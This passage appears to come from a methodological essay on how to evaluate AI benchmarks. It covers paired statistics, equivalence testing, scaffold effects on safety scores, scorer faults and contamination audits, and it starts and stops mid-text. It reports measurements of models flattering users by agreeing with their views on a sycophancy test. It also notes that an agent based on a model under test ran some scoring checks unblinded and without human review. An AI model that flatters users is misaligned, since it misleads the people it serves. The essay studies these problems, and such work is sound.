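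Option order can produce a perfect score. One version of TruthfulQA lists the correct answers before the wrong ones, and when Li and colleagues used it, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 100% on an early run. A model that always preferred the first option would also have scored 100%. The team switched to a version with one correct answer per question and shuffled the options.

It is best to change one condition at a time. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models answer 100 multiple-choice questions from descriptions written by copies of the same model. In the baseline, one copy passed on the question as fully as possible. In the other conditions, one or more copies deleted parts of it, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant text. Several models scored higher with the damaged descriptions, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the models had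 memorised material related to the benchmark. But when several copies were used, the answering model received more descriptions as well as worse ones. Extra descriptions might help even a model that has memorised nothing, for instance if a copy works out part of the answer while rewriting. A baseline with the same number of intact descriptions would have separated the effect of damage from the effect of number.

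### Comparing question by question

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right with the original prompt and 390 right with a reworded one, so its score falls from 80% to 78%. Comparing the marks for each question might show that 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right.

These counts also show how precise the comparison is. With n questions, b losses and c gains, the standard error of the difference is

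√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error of the difference here is √(50 − 0.2) / 500, or 1.4 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the two runs as separate samples of questions would calculate 2.6 points. Pairing the answers removes the uncertainty about whether one run happened to get easier questions.

A benchmark's overall score can barely move even when many individual marks change. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran one set of factual questions both directly and through a scaffold that splits up each question. The overall score fell by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the marks changed. The score moves much further when most changes are in the same direction. On CyberMetric, Berriche and colleagues found that 274 of Primus-Merged's 500 marks changed between temperature 0 and the documented sampling settings. The two scores differ by 40 points, or 200 questions,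 so 237 marks must have changed in one direction and 37 in the other.

Some marks change even when the test stays the same, so the evaluator should run the original condition twice and count the marks that change. If 8% of marks change between two identical runs and 9% change after rewording, run-to-run variation accounts for most of the changes after rewording.

### The paired bootstrap

The standard-error formula works for a simple difference between two percentages. For other results, such as a ratio or a rank, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions:

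1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep both marks for every question drawn, and calculate the difference between the two conditions.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

In the rewording example, the interval runs from about −4.8 to +0.8 points. If several models and scaffolds answered the same question, the evaluator has to keep all the marks for that question together when resampling, because 24 responses to one question carry less information than responses to 24 different questions. Gringras resamples this way 2,000 times.

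Drawing the original and changed marks independently is a common mistake. Li and colleagues found it in their own early code, where one result of about 9.5 had an interval 26.4 wide. They replaced the method but didn't run both versions on the same data, so the size of the error is unknown.

The bootstrap estimates only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It doesn't account for differences between repeated runs or the possibility that an untested prompt would have moved the score further.

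### Why a non-significant difference is not robustness

The interval from −4.8 to +0.8 includes zero, so the two-point fall is not statistically significant. But a four-point fall is also compatible with the data, so the result does not show that rewording has no effect. A non-significant result is not enough to show that a model is robust, because testing it on fewer questions widens the interval and makes a significant difference less likely.

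Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the conditions make no meaningful difference. The evaluator first sets a margin, such as ±2 points, and then tests two claims: that the score falls by at least 2 points, and that it rises by at least 2. The evaluator can call the conditions equivalent only if the data reject both claims. This procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". At the usual 5% level, it is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the rewording example, that interval runs from −4.3 to +0.3, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

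Showing that two scores are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many questions. If 10% of marks change between conditions and the gains and losses balance exactly, a 200-question test has a 90% interval of about ±3.7 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 680 questions. An evaluator would need about 2,100 to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within ±2 points when the true difference is zero.

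The margin should depend on how people will use the score. If a company is choosing between two models that are three points apart, a two-point shift in each score could reverse their order, so ±2 is too wide. The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin can make any difference look acceptable.

### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras used these methods to test whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold. The six models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 2,617 questions came from four sources:

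- BBQ, with 800 multiple-choice questions on social bias
- TruthfulQA, with 817 multiple-choice questions on common falsehoods
- XSTest and OR-Bench, with 500 requests, of which a model should refuse 125 and answer the rest
- a sycophancy test, with 500 questions in which a user expresses views and the model can agree or resist

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons step by step and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call, and combines the results.

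Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and a margin of ±2 points before collecting the data.

| Condition | Safe responses | Difference from direct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
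| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The drops under ReAct and the critic are statistically significant, but both are equivalent to no change within the margin (90% intervals −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, respectively). With this many responses, a test can detect effects too small to matter. The change under map-reduce is well outside the margin, at about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

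But these averages cover four benchmarks with different definitions of "safe". Of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, only four are equivalent within ±2 points. The critic's average effect of −0.8 comes from gains and losses that nearly cancel. The critic raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, probably because looking for bias made the models reluctant to name anyone.

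The differences between models are even larger. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user on the sycophancy test. It omits Gemini because of the excluded responses.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
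| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce has large effects on sycophancy in Opus and Llama, but in opposite directions, which can't be seen from the change of +0.4 alone.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's political views, values or opinions in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and resisted agreeing in only 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. Llama mentioned them about half as often as Opus. These mentions can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek made them more often than Opus but lost only 4.2 points.

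Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus's results are excluded, the drop in scores under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. No independent team has yet repeated the experiment with different software.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

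Scores may have fallen under map-reduce because of how the questions were split, rather than because the models became less safe. When a model split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the calls that handled the sub-questions treated them as open-ended. The final call received the original question again and had to match their answers to one of the options.

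Gringras confirmed from the logs of 150 map-reduce runs that the scaffold had changed the response format partway through the test. Some of the runs had no answer options to begin with. Option markers such as "(A)" appeared in the input to 75 of the calls that split up the question, but in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions.

Gringras then added the options and an instruction to consider them to every sub-question. Five models answered the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA in each condition.

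| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and recovered 103 of them (60%) when they had the options. Some of that gain may come from the added instruction or from variation between runs. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the loss. In a related test, asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

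A company that runs multiple-choice questions through this map-reduce scaffold would see the full 7.3-point drop. But users rarely give an assistant lettered options, so the drop is weak evidence about how safe map-reduce is in ordinary use.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested response format separately. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each version directly and through a scaffold that included the full question in every call, for a total of 4,400 responses. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but describes the experiment as exploratory.

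| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format moved the score by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five benchmarks. It could also have a large effect in either direction on factual recall, where the result looks stable but the test had only ten questions and the interval runs from −16 to +15.

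The gaps between multiple-choice and open-ended scores reflect changes in both the response format and the scoring method. A fixed rule extracted the letter from multiple-choice responses, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise open-ended scores even if the models' answers were equally good. Equal leniency on every benchmark can't explain why MMLU scores fell, but the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so its leniency may have varied. Gringras had another language model check 30 open-ended BBQ responses, and it found no lenient marks. That is reassuring but doesn't rule out errors on the sycophancy questions, where the gap is largest.

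An evaluator could separate the two changes by having the judge also mark the stored multiple-choice responses. Both scorers would be marking the same responses, so any difference between the judge's marks and the extractor's would come from the scorer. People would still need to check a sample of the open-ended marks, because a judge that marks letter answers accurately may still be too lenient with written ones.

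Removing the options can also break a question. Three of the 50 MMLU questions referred to options that were no longer there. Excluding those three questions reduced the multiple-choice advantage from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly.

The ranking also changed with the format. On the 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form (57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus) and Opus did best in open-ended form (75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2). But Opus was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the main experiment, which asked 500 multiple-choice questions directly, so the reversal may depend partly on which 70 questions were sampled.

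### Trying every reasonable analysis

Results can also depend on choices evaluators make after collecting the responses, such as which scorer to use. An earlier version of Gringras's paper detected refusals with keywords. Compared with the LLM judge, the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One effect for DeepSeek was −14.2 points with the keyword rule and +3.6 with the judge.

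How unreadable answers are scored can have the same effect. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini's share of unreadable answers rose from 1.0% to 3.4% with ReAct. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

A specification curve shows how much such choices matter. The evaluator lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots the results in order of size. Gringras's main curve varies three choices:

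- all four benchmarks, all except sycophancy, or all except XSTest and OR-Bench
- all six models, all except Opus, or all except DeepSeek
- unreadable answers counted as unsafe, or excluded

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses. Each gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means the scaffold makes safe responses less likely. For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, and the effect was significant in all 18 analyses. The effect was significant in 15 for the critic and 12 for ReAct.

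Gringras also ran a wider curve with nine choices and 384 analyses. Map-reduce was harmful in 249 of the 256 analyses that included it, and significantly so in 233. The result for the critic was much less stable. It made responses slightly less safe in the main analysis but significantly safer in 74.2% of the wider set.

The 18 analyses reuse the same responses, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. If map-reduce drops the answer options, the omission affects all 18. The curve also covers only the choices someone thought to vary. Gringras's plan listed 29 such choices and projected 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, far more than the paper reports.

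### The contrast selectivity ratio

Li and colleagues use the ratio from their ToxiGen test, the contrast selectivity ratio (CSR), to measure whether a score responds more to a question's content than to its format or wording. They make three changes of each type to every question and average the size of the resulting score changes for each type. The CSR is the average for content changes divided by the larger of the averages for format and wording changes.

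A CSR above 1 means content changes moved the marks more than either type of surface change did. On TruthfulQA, the CSR was 13.0 for Qwen (95% interval 10.5 to 17.7) and 8.3 for Mistral (6.7 to 10.3).

A change in format can alter the parse rate, and the CSR then measures the extractor. In an early version of the TruthfulQA test, the extractor could read only 44% of Qwen's answers, and the harness marked the rest wrong. Suppose 70% of the readable answers are correct. A format change that raises the parse rate from 44% to 60% would then raise the score from 30.8% to 42.0%, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. Li and colleagues switched to log-probability scoring to avoid this. They recommend a parse rate of at least 95% for any scorer that extracts answers with patterns, and the evaluator should check this rate in every condition.

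**Answers that should stay the same.** On BBQ, the content changes swap one social group for another, and a fair model should give the same answer, so a good model should get a low CSR. Qwen's content difference of 0.00 on BBQ is no evidence of fairness, though. It scored only 34% on questions with three options, about what guessing would achieve, and a model that ignored the questions and always chose the same option would produce both numbers. Evaluators have to decide before the test whether each content change should alter the answer.

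The CSR can also be high just because its denominator, the larger surface difference, is small. Mistral scored 84.9 on XSTest, where that difference was 0.012, or about seven changed marks out of 600. Three more changed marks would have lowered the ratio to about 59. Li and colleagues reject a CSR if the larger surface difference is below 0.02. The ratio also ignores direction, so a model that moved from right to wrong answers would score the same as one that responded correctly. Reporting the three differences separately is usually clearer.

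### When the ranking changes

People often use benchmarks to decide which of several models is better. Scores can move without affecting that decision, for example when every model loses five points.

In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues compared each benchmark's original ranking of ten models with the ranking from their standard harness. All the models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.47 on the MMLU subset, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

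The choice of questions doesn't explain these shifts. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 paired bootstrap samples. But the standard harness changed several settings at once and also repaired faults. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, in some cases because its original outputs had contained hardly any readable answers. The shifts therefore show how much faulty pipelines can distort a ranking, but they probably overstate how much the ranking would change between two sound pipelines.

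Two benchmarks for the same skill can also rank models differently. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, but their rankings of the ten models agreed only weakly (a Kendall correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different scoring rules.

Changing the scaffold can reorder models too. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on τ-bench with each of its four bundled scaffolds. The same model's score differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under one scaffold and came last under another. But each combination had only 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and the team estimates that chance alone could produce variation of a similar size. The results justify a larger test, but they don't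 establish which scaffold suits which model.

Comparisons can also become unfair if a developer supplies its own harness. Suppose a model scores 60% with a benchmark's standard harness and 90% with one that uses features its developer designed. Only the 60% can be fairly compared with other models' scores from the standard harness, but the 90% is still informative for someone who would use the model with those features.

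### What rewording can't detect

Evaluators also reword questions to look for memorisation. A model that saw a public benchmark during training may do better on the published wording than on a rewrite. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write two new versions of each question with the same numbers, facts and answer. For each question they calculate

D = mark on the published version − average mark on the new versions

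The average of D is the public-form advantage. It can be positive even if the model has never seen the benchmark, because a rewrite may be harder to understand. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, in which rewording alone produced a gap of about 21 points in models used as uncontaminated references.

Evaluators use a negative control to estimate how much rewording lowers scores when memorisation is impossible. They write new questions, keep them private, and reword them in the same way as the public ones. If rewording lowers scores more on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation may account for the difference.

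The private questions may not lose exactly as much from rewording as the public ones would. Opoku and Banahene therefore state a limit, ρ, on how far the two costs could differ. If the interval for the public-form advantage runs from L to U, and the interval for the private questions runs from l to u, the advantage due to exposure lies between

L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ

Suppose the public questions show an advantage of 6 points, with an interval from 2 to 10, and the private ones show 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5. The advantage due to exposure then lies between −3 and 11 points if ρ = 0, and between −5 and 13 if ρ = 2. The public results alone suggest memorisation, but the corrected results are also compatible with no memorisation. Opoku and Banahene report results for a range of ρ values that they chose in advance, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on ρ.

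An audit of five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, found no sign of an advantage from prior exposure to the benchmarks. The upper limit on that advantage was about five points or less in four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, but as high as 21 in others. The formal rule for claiming contamination would have caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so the fact that it flagged no contamination is very weak evidence that there was none.

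A more basic limit is that an audit comparing scores on published and rewritten questions can miss much of the effect of contamination. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions, then tested them on those questions and on rewrites that were not in the training data. Compared with questions left out of training, scores rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on the rewrites. The audit would detect only the difference of about 6 points, and the researchers estimate that it misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

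The likely reason is that the models learned the numbers and answers along with the wording, and the rewrites kept the same numbers and answers. Leaked questions can therefore inflate a score even if it doesn't drop when the questions are reworded. Testing for this inflation requires new questions of similar difficulty with different answers, though a lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder.

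### One standard pipeline or several

Using one standard pipeline makes scores comparable because every model gets the same prompt, token budget and scorer, and nobody can choose settings that favor a particular model. It also costs less, and people can find and fix faults in one place.

The same test settings can suit some models better than others. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 ranked far ahead of Qwen3.6 under log-probability scoring, but Qwen3.6 ranked far ahead when the models wrote their answers. If a standard required either method, the ranking would be consistent, but readers would not see that it depends on the method. Berriche and colleagues accept that some of their choices are debatable, including how to extract answers and whether to give partial credit, and they present their harness as a diagnostic tool.

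Running the benchmark under several conditions shows how much the score depends on them. Suppose model A scores 82%, 80% and 79% with three reasonable prompts, while model B scores 78%, 79% and 81%. If the first prompt is the standard one, A leads by four points. Across all three, A's average lead is one point, and B scores higher on the third. Reporting only the standard score would make the choice between the models look much easier than it is.

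The spread tends to grow as evaluators add conditions, so the spreads in two reports are comparable only if the conditions were the same. A faulty condition can make every model look unstable, and an average over conditions can hide opposite movements, as it did for Opus and Llama. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single safety score, averaged over the four benchmarks, would separate the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is too wide to support either using such a score or dismissing it.

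The best default is to publish each model's standard score alongside its scores under a few other conditions fixed in advance. Someone choosing a model for a product should give the most weight to the score from the condition closest to that product, even if it isn't the standard one. Gringras goes further and argues that safety tests should cover each configuration separately, which is reasonable when a wrong decision could do serious harm.

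Testing several conditions need not require a full run for each. To try other scorers and denominators, the evaluator only has to re-score the stored outputs. For conditions that need new outputs, the evaluator can start with a random sample of questions. If 10% of marks change in a sample of 500 questions, the 90% interval is about ±2.3 points, which is narrow enough to detect a shift like the one under map-reduce. The evaluator then needs the full set only if the sample suggests a shift near the margin, or if two models are too close to separate.

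## Turning the checks into a verdict

An evaluator who fixes a margin in advance can reach one of three verdicts about a change in test conditions. The score is robust if the whole 90% interval for the change in score lies inside the margin, and condition-dependent if the whole interval lies beyond it. Otherwise the result is unresolved. None of these verdicts means much if an earlier check has failed.

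### Why the order matters

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes a fault in the released scorer for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The scorer searches for the exact phrase "The answer is X." and picks an option at random if it finds no match. Most models in the study put the letter in brackets, so the scorer replaced their answers with random picks. A Llama model's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same stored outputs once the scorer accepted the letter with or without brackets.

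Every later check on the 44.8% would have been misleading. People who read the answers marked wrong would have found many right ones and might have blamed the answer key. If a new prompt had led the model to drop the brackets, its score would have risen sharply, and the evaluator might have concluded that the model's knowledge depended on the prompt's wording.

Gringras found a similar fault in a side experiment with three software packages for building agents. On a test of factual recall, the same models appeared to score 48 points higher with CrewAI than with the OpenAI Agents SDK. When the extractor found no clear answer, it accepted any standalone capital letter, including the pronoun "I". The models mostly gave single letters with CrewAI's template, while their responses with the SDK's template averaged 765 characters and often began with "I". Restricting the extractor to the letters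 A to E reduced the gap to 15 points.

Gringras found this fault by comparing pairs of raw outputs. The specification curve did not reveal it, presumably because every analysis on the curve started from the same misread answers and so reached the same wrong result.

| Failed check | What the evaluator can no longer interpret |
|---|---|
| The extractor can read the answers | any accuracy figure, and the error rates from a hand audit |
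| The scorer marks them correctly | the size and direction of a change in score |
| The change reached the model | an unchanged score |
| The test has enough questions | a difference that is not significant |

Some evaluators build the order into their software. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a consistency test that runs preliminary checks in a fixed sequence. One check confirms that the model can answer the original question. The software logs failed cases but leaves them out of the consistency rates. This removes meaningless comparisons, but each model's rate then covers only the questions that model passed, so the rates of a strong and a weak model cover different questions.

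After a repair, the evaluator has to go back to the earliest check that the repair could affect. Li and colleagues introduced a new fault while fixing an old one. When they compared their results before and after all repairs, the verdict had changed for seven of their ten combinations of model and benchmark.

### The six-point gate

Li and colleagues drew up a gate, a set of six conditions that a result must meet before anyone treats it as confirmed. It is meant for evaluations that a company gives to a regulator or a buyer, who sees only the final numbers. It applies separately to each combination of model and benchmark.

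| Check | Condition | In the team's own software |
|---|---|---|
| G1: scored input | fewer than 20% silent no-ops in the scored prompts, and a parse rate of at least 95% if patterns extract the answers | partly in place |
| G2: better than guessing | an original score at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline | in place |
| G3: usable ratio | a difference of at least 0.02 from format or wording changes, whichever is larger | in place |
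| G4: paired uncertainty | a bootstrap that keeps all the marks for a question together | in place |
| G5: expected response | a statement of whether the content change should alter the answer | proposed |
| G6: checked repairs | for every repair, an inspection of the outputs and a test that fails if the fault returns | proposed |

G3 applies to the contrast selectivity ratio, which has that surface difference as its denominator.

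The team then assigns each result a status. It goes down this list and stops at the first description that fits:

1. **Ineligible:** the software can't check whether the changes reach the scored input.
2. **Failed:** the result fails G2, G3 or G4.
3. **Scorer unvalidated:** nobody has compared the scorer with human marks or a reference.
4. **Ineligible:** the ratio doesn't suit the benchmark, as on BBQ, where a fair model should ignore the content change.
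5. **Exploratory:** G5 or G6 is not yet in place.
6. **Confirmed:** the result passes all six checks.

The table shows the outcome for the ten combinations, with each model's original score.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 65.5%, ineligible | 67.0%, ineligible |
| BBQ | 34.0%, failed | 42.5%, ineligible |
| XSTest | 62.0%, scorer unvalidated | 56.5%, failed |
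| ToxiGen | 78.5%, scorer unvalidated | 76.5%, scorer unvalidated |
| TruthfulQA | 48.5%, exploratory | 52.0%, exploratory |

In total, three are ineligible, three have an unvalidated scorer, two failed, two are exploratory and none are confirmed. On CrowS-Pairs, most changes edited a field that the scorer doesn't read. Qwen's BBQ score is less than a point above the 33.3% expected from guessing, but G2 requires a lead of about 6.7 points. The XSTest scorer uses ten search patterns to detect refusals, and nobody checked how many refusals they miss.

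The separate statuses are useful because each calls for different work. For example, an unvalidated scorer needs a hand audit, while an ineligible result may need a different benchmark or metric. Li and colleagues suggest responding to a failed result with better evidence or a revised threshold. Revising the threshold is risky, because a threshold lowered after a result has failed no longer works as a test.

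The gate also runs the numerical checks before the scorer check, which is odd. Li and colleagues argue that a failed numerical check is the most specific thing they can report. But Mistral's 56.5% on XSTest comes from the unvalidated search patterns, so we can't tell whether the model or the scorer caused the failure. If the third and fourth steps came before G2 to G4, both failures would disappear. The ten results would then be four ineligible, four with an unvalidated scorer and two exploratory. Evaluators who adopt the gate should probably use that order.

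### Why the gate confirmed nothing

G5 and G6 exist only as proposals, so no result could get past "exploratory", even from a flawless benchmark. Li and colleagues call the zero procedural and draw no conclusion from it about the five benchmarks.

With G5 and G6 in place, the two TruthfulQA results would count as confirmed, because the intervals for their ratios lie well above 1. But the content changes behind both ratios reversed every mark, probably because only the answer key changed, and the gate has no check for this.

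A confirmed result also wouldn't show that the answers changed in the right way, because the ratio ignores direction. The original plan included a human audit that could have supported a stronger claim. The team dropped the audit and, as the plan required in that case, renamed the metric from "construct sensitivity ratio" to "contrast selectivity ratio".

The list of statuses also has a gap. A confirmed result is "selective" if the interval for its ratio lies wholly above 1 and "non-selective" if it lies wholly below. A result that passed all six checks would have no status if its interval contained 1, as Mistral's does on CrowS-Pairs (0.99 to 1.98). The obvious label for such a result would be "unresolved".

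### Moving the thresholds

Li and colleagues describe their thresholds as engineering choices. The counts stayed the same when they set the minimum surface difference in G3 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the limit on silent no-ops to 5%, 10% and 20%.

The published differences make it possible to try stricter values of G3.

| Minimum surface difference | Ineligible | Scorer unvalidated | Failed | Exploratory |
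|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.07 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A minimum of 0.07 is defensible because it is roughly two standard errors for a score near 50% on 200 questions. Li and colleagues write that a minimum of 0.10 would reclassify the TruthfulQA results. By their figures, this is true of Qwen, whose larger surface difference is 0.077, but not of Mistral, whose difference is 0.120.

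A stricter G3 may not be an improvement, because G3 rejects models for being stable. A model whose answers never changed with format or wording would have a surface difference of zero and would fail at any threshold. G3 is necessary only because dividing by a tiny surface difference produces a meaningless ratio. Evaluators who report the differences instead of their ratio can drop G3.

For tasks with two possible answers, G2 defines the baseline as the score from always choosing the more common one. The team uses 50% for XSTest, which is right only if the sample is evenly split between the two classes. If one class made up 56% of the questions, Qwen's 62.0% would no longer be two standard errors above the baseline, and its result would fail too.

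The largest uncertainty concerns G1. The paper's table of silent no-op rates shows 100% on the scored prompts for both TruthfulQA and BBQ. The threshold test uses an assumed rate of 0% for both because the team had since repaired the prompt builder, but the paper has no table of rates after the repair. If the rates were still 100%, neither TruthfulQA result would remain exploratory. Of the ten results, six would be ineligible, three would have an unvalidated scorer and one would have failed.

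Gates can also be faulty. Im tested gates of another kind, which reviewed an agent's planned database changes before they took effect. None had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, and the strongest trend was in the wrong direction. According to the logs, the gate assembled its evidence badly when the shop's tools returned long outputs, a fault that could not have been located from success rates alone. An evaluator can test a gate on results with known faults, just as one tests a scorer on answers known to be wrong.

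### Eighteen checks without an overall result

Gringras instead ran 18 separate checks on the experiment that compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Six concerned the scoring, three evasive answers, two MMLU and seven the rest of the pipeline. These checks cover more than the six-point gate, which has no check for evasive answers. But no rule combines the 18 results into a status, and Gringras gives no overall count of passes and failures for the open-ended tests.

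In the check with the clearest result, GPT-5.2 re-scored 200 stored responses. Its marks matched the original marks in 179 of 198 cases (90.4%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 94%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.79. If all 19 disagreements were errors in the same direction, they would shift a score by 9.6 points, about twice the format gap on BBQ.

But these responses came from the main scaffold experiment, so the check provides no direct evidence about the judge that marked the open-ended answers. Gringras says the result does not mean the open-ended scoring passed validation. Two language models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

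The other five scoring checks are weaker. According to the saved records, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, carried them out without blinding, and no person reviewed its decisions. The agent set its criteria before it saw any samples, according to the audit's records, but Gringras found no timestamp to prove it. Some results in the report on evasive answers were reinterpreted after the fact. Gringras concludes that the scoring error on each benchmark is still unresolved.

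Under Li and colleagues' status rule, the open-ended results would therefore count as having an unvalidated scorer. Gaps of 5 to 20 points may well be real, and the largest would be hard to explain by judging errors alone. But 18 checks don't validate the scorer when the most important check, a blind human audit of the open-ended marks, is missing.

A scorer can be validated overall and still be unfit for comparing two conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an automatic judge of whether a model's replies accepted the user's claims. Measured against labels from another language model, Mistral Large 3, the judge found 69% of the acceptances in one condition but only 36% in another, so two conditions with the same true rate could have looked very different. The study withholds comparisons between conditions when the scorer is unreliable for them, whatever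 its overall accuracy. Because the labels also came from a language model, a disagreement between them and the judge doesn't establish which is right.

### What a passed check allows someone to claim

BenchAudit, the program by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, summarises its results on a validity card that marks each item "pass", "fail" or "not probed". An item that is not probed never counts as a pass. When an ordinary report doesn't mention a problem, readers tend to assume that the researchers looked for it and didn't find it, although they may not have looked.

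The card also limits what people may conclude from the score. These limits depend mainly on what the scorer checks and on whether the model or the scaffold makes the decisions under test.

| What the scorer checks | Who makes the decisions | Strongest claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true result | the model | the model's ability, if others can replay the run | ComtradeBench after both repairs |
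| the outcome | not controlled | performance of the model and scaffold together | τ-bench |
| a specification | not probed | compliance with the specification | BFCL |
| form | the scaffold | compliance of the agent's report about itself | ComtradeBench as released |

A verdict that states how the scorer did on the checks and what the score describes is more informative than a single label such as "valid". For example, τ-bench's scorer passes because it correctly rejected a corrupted database entry and a wrong answer, but the benchmark doesn't control the scaffold, so the score describes only the model and scaffold together.

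A pass still covers only the probes that someone ran. τ-bench passed its probes even though an agent that does nothing can succeed on more than a third of its airline tasks. The card should therefore list the probes and the number of questions they covered.

A check may also be marked "not probed" only because it was too expensive. BenchAudit tests scorers without calling a language model, so it can't probe an LLM judge. Benchmarks that use LLM judges will have more gaps on their cards, but those gaps aren't evidence that their scorers are worse.

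### When to adjust a score and when to withhold it

If a judge favours long answers, an evaluator may want to subtract the effect of length from its scores. The technique is called residualization, and it has the form

adjusted score = raw score − the part that surface features predict

Subtracting the effect of surface features, such as length, comments in code, and words shared with the question, always produces a number, but the adjusted score can be less valid than the original. For example, answers that share words with the question may score higher because they are more relevant, in which case the subtraction removes a real difference in quality.

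In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) propose a rule for when to subtract and what to claim afterwards. The rule uses AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one. It also requires labels from a source independent of the score.

1. If there are pairs that differ only in their surface features, compare the scores within each pair and skip the remaining steps.
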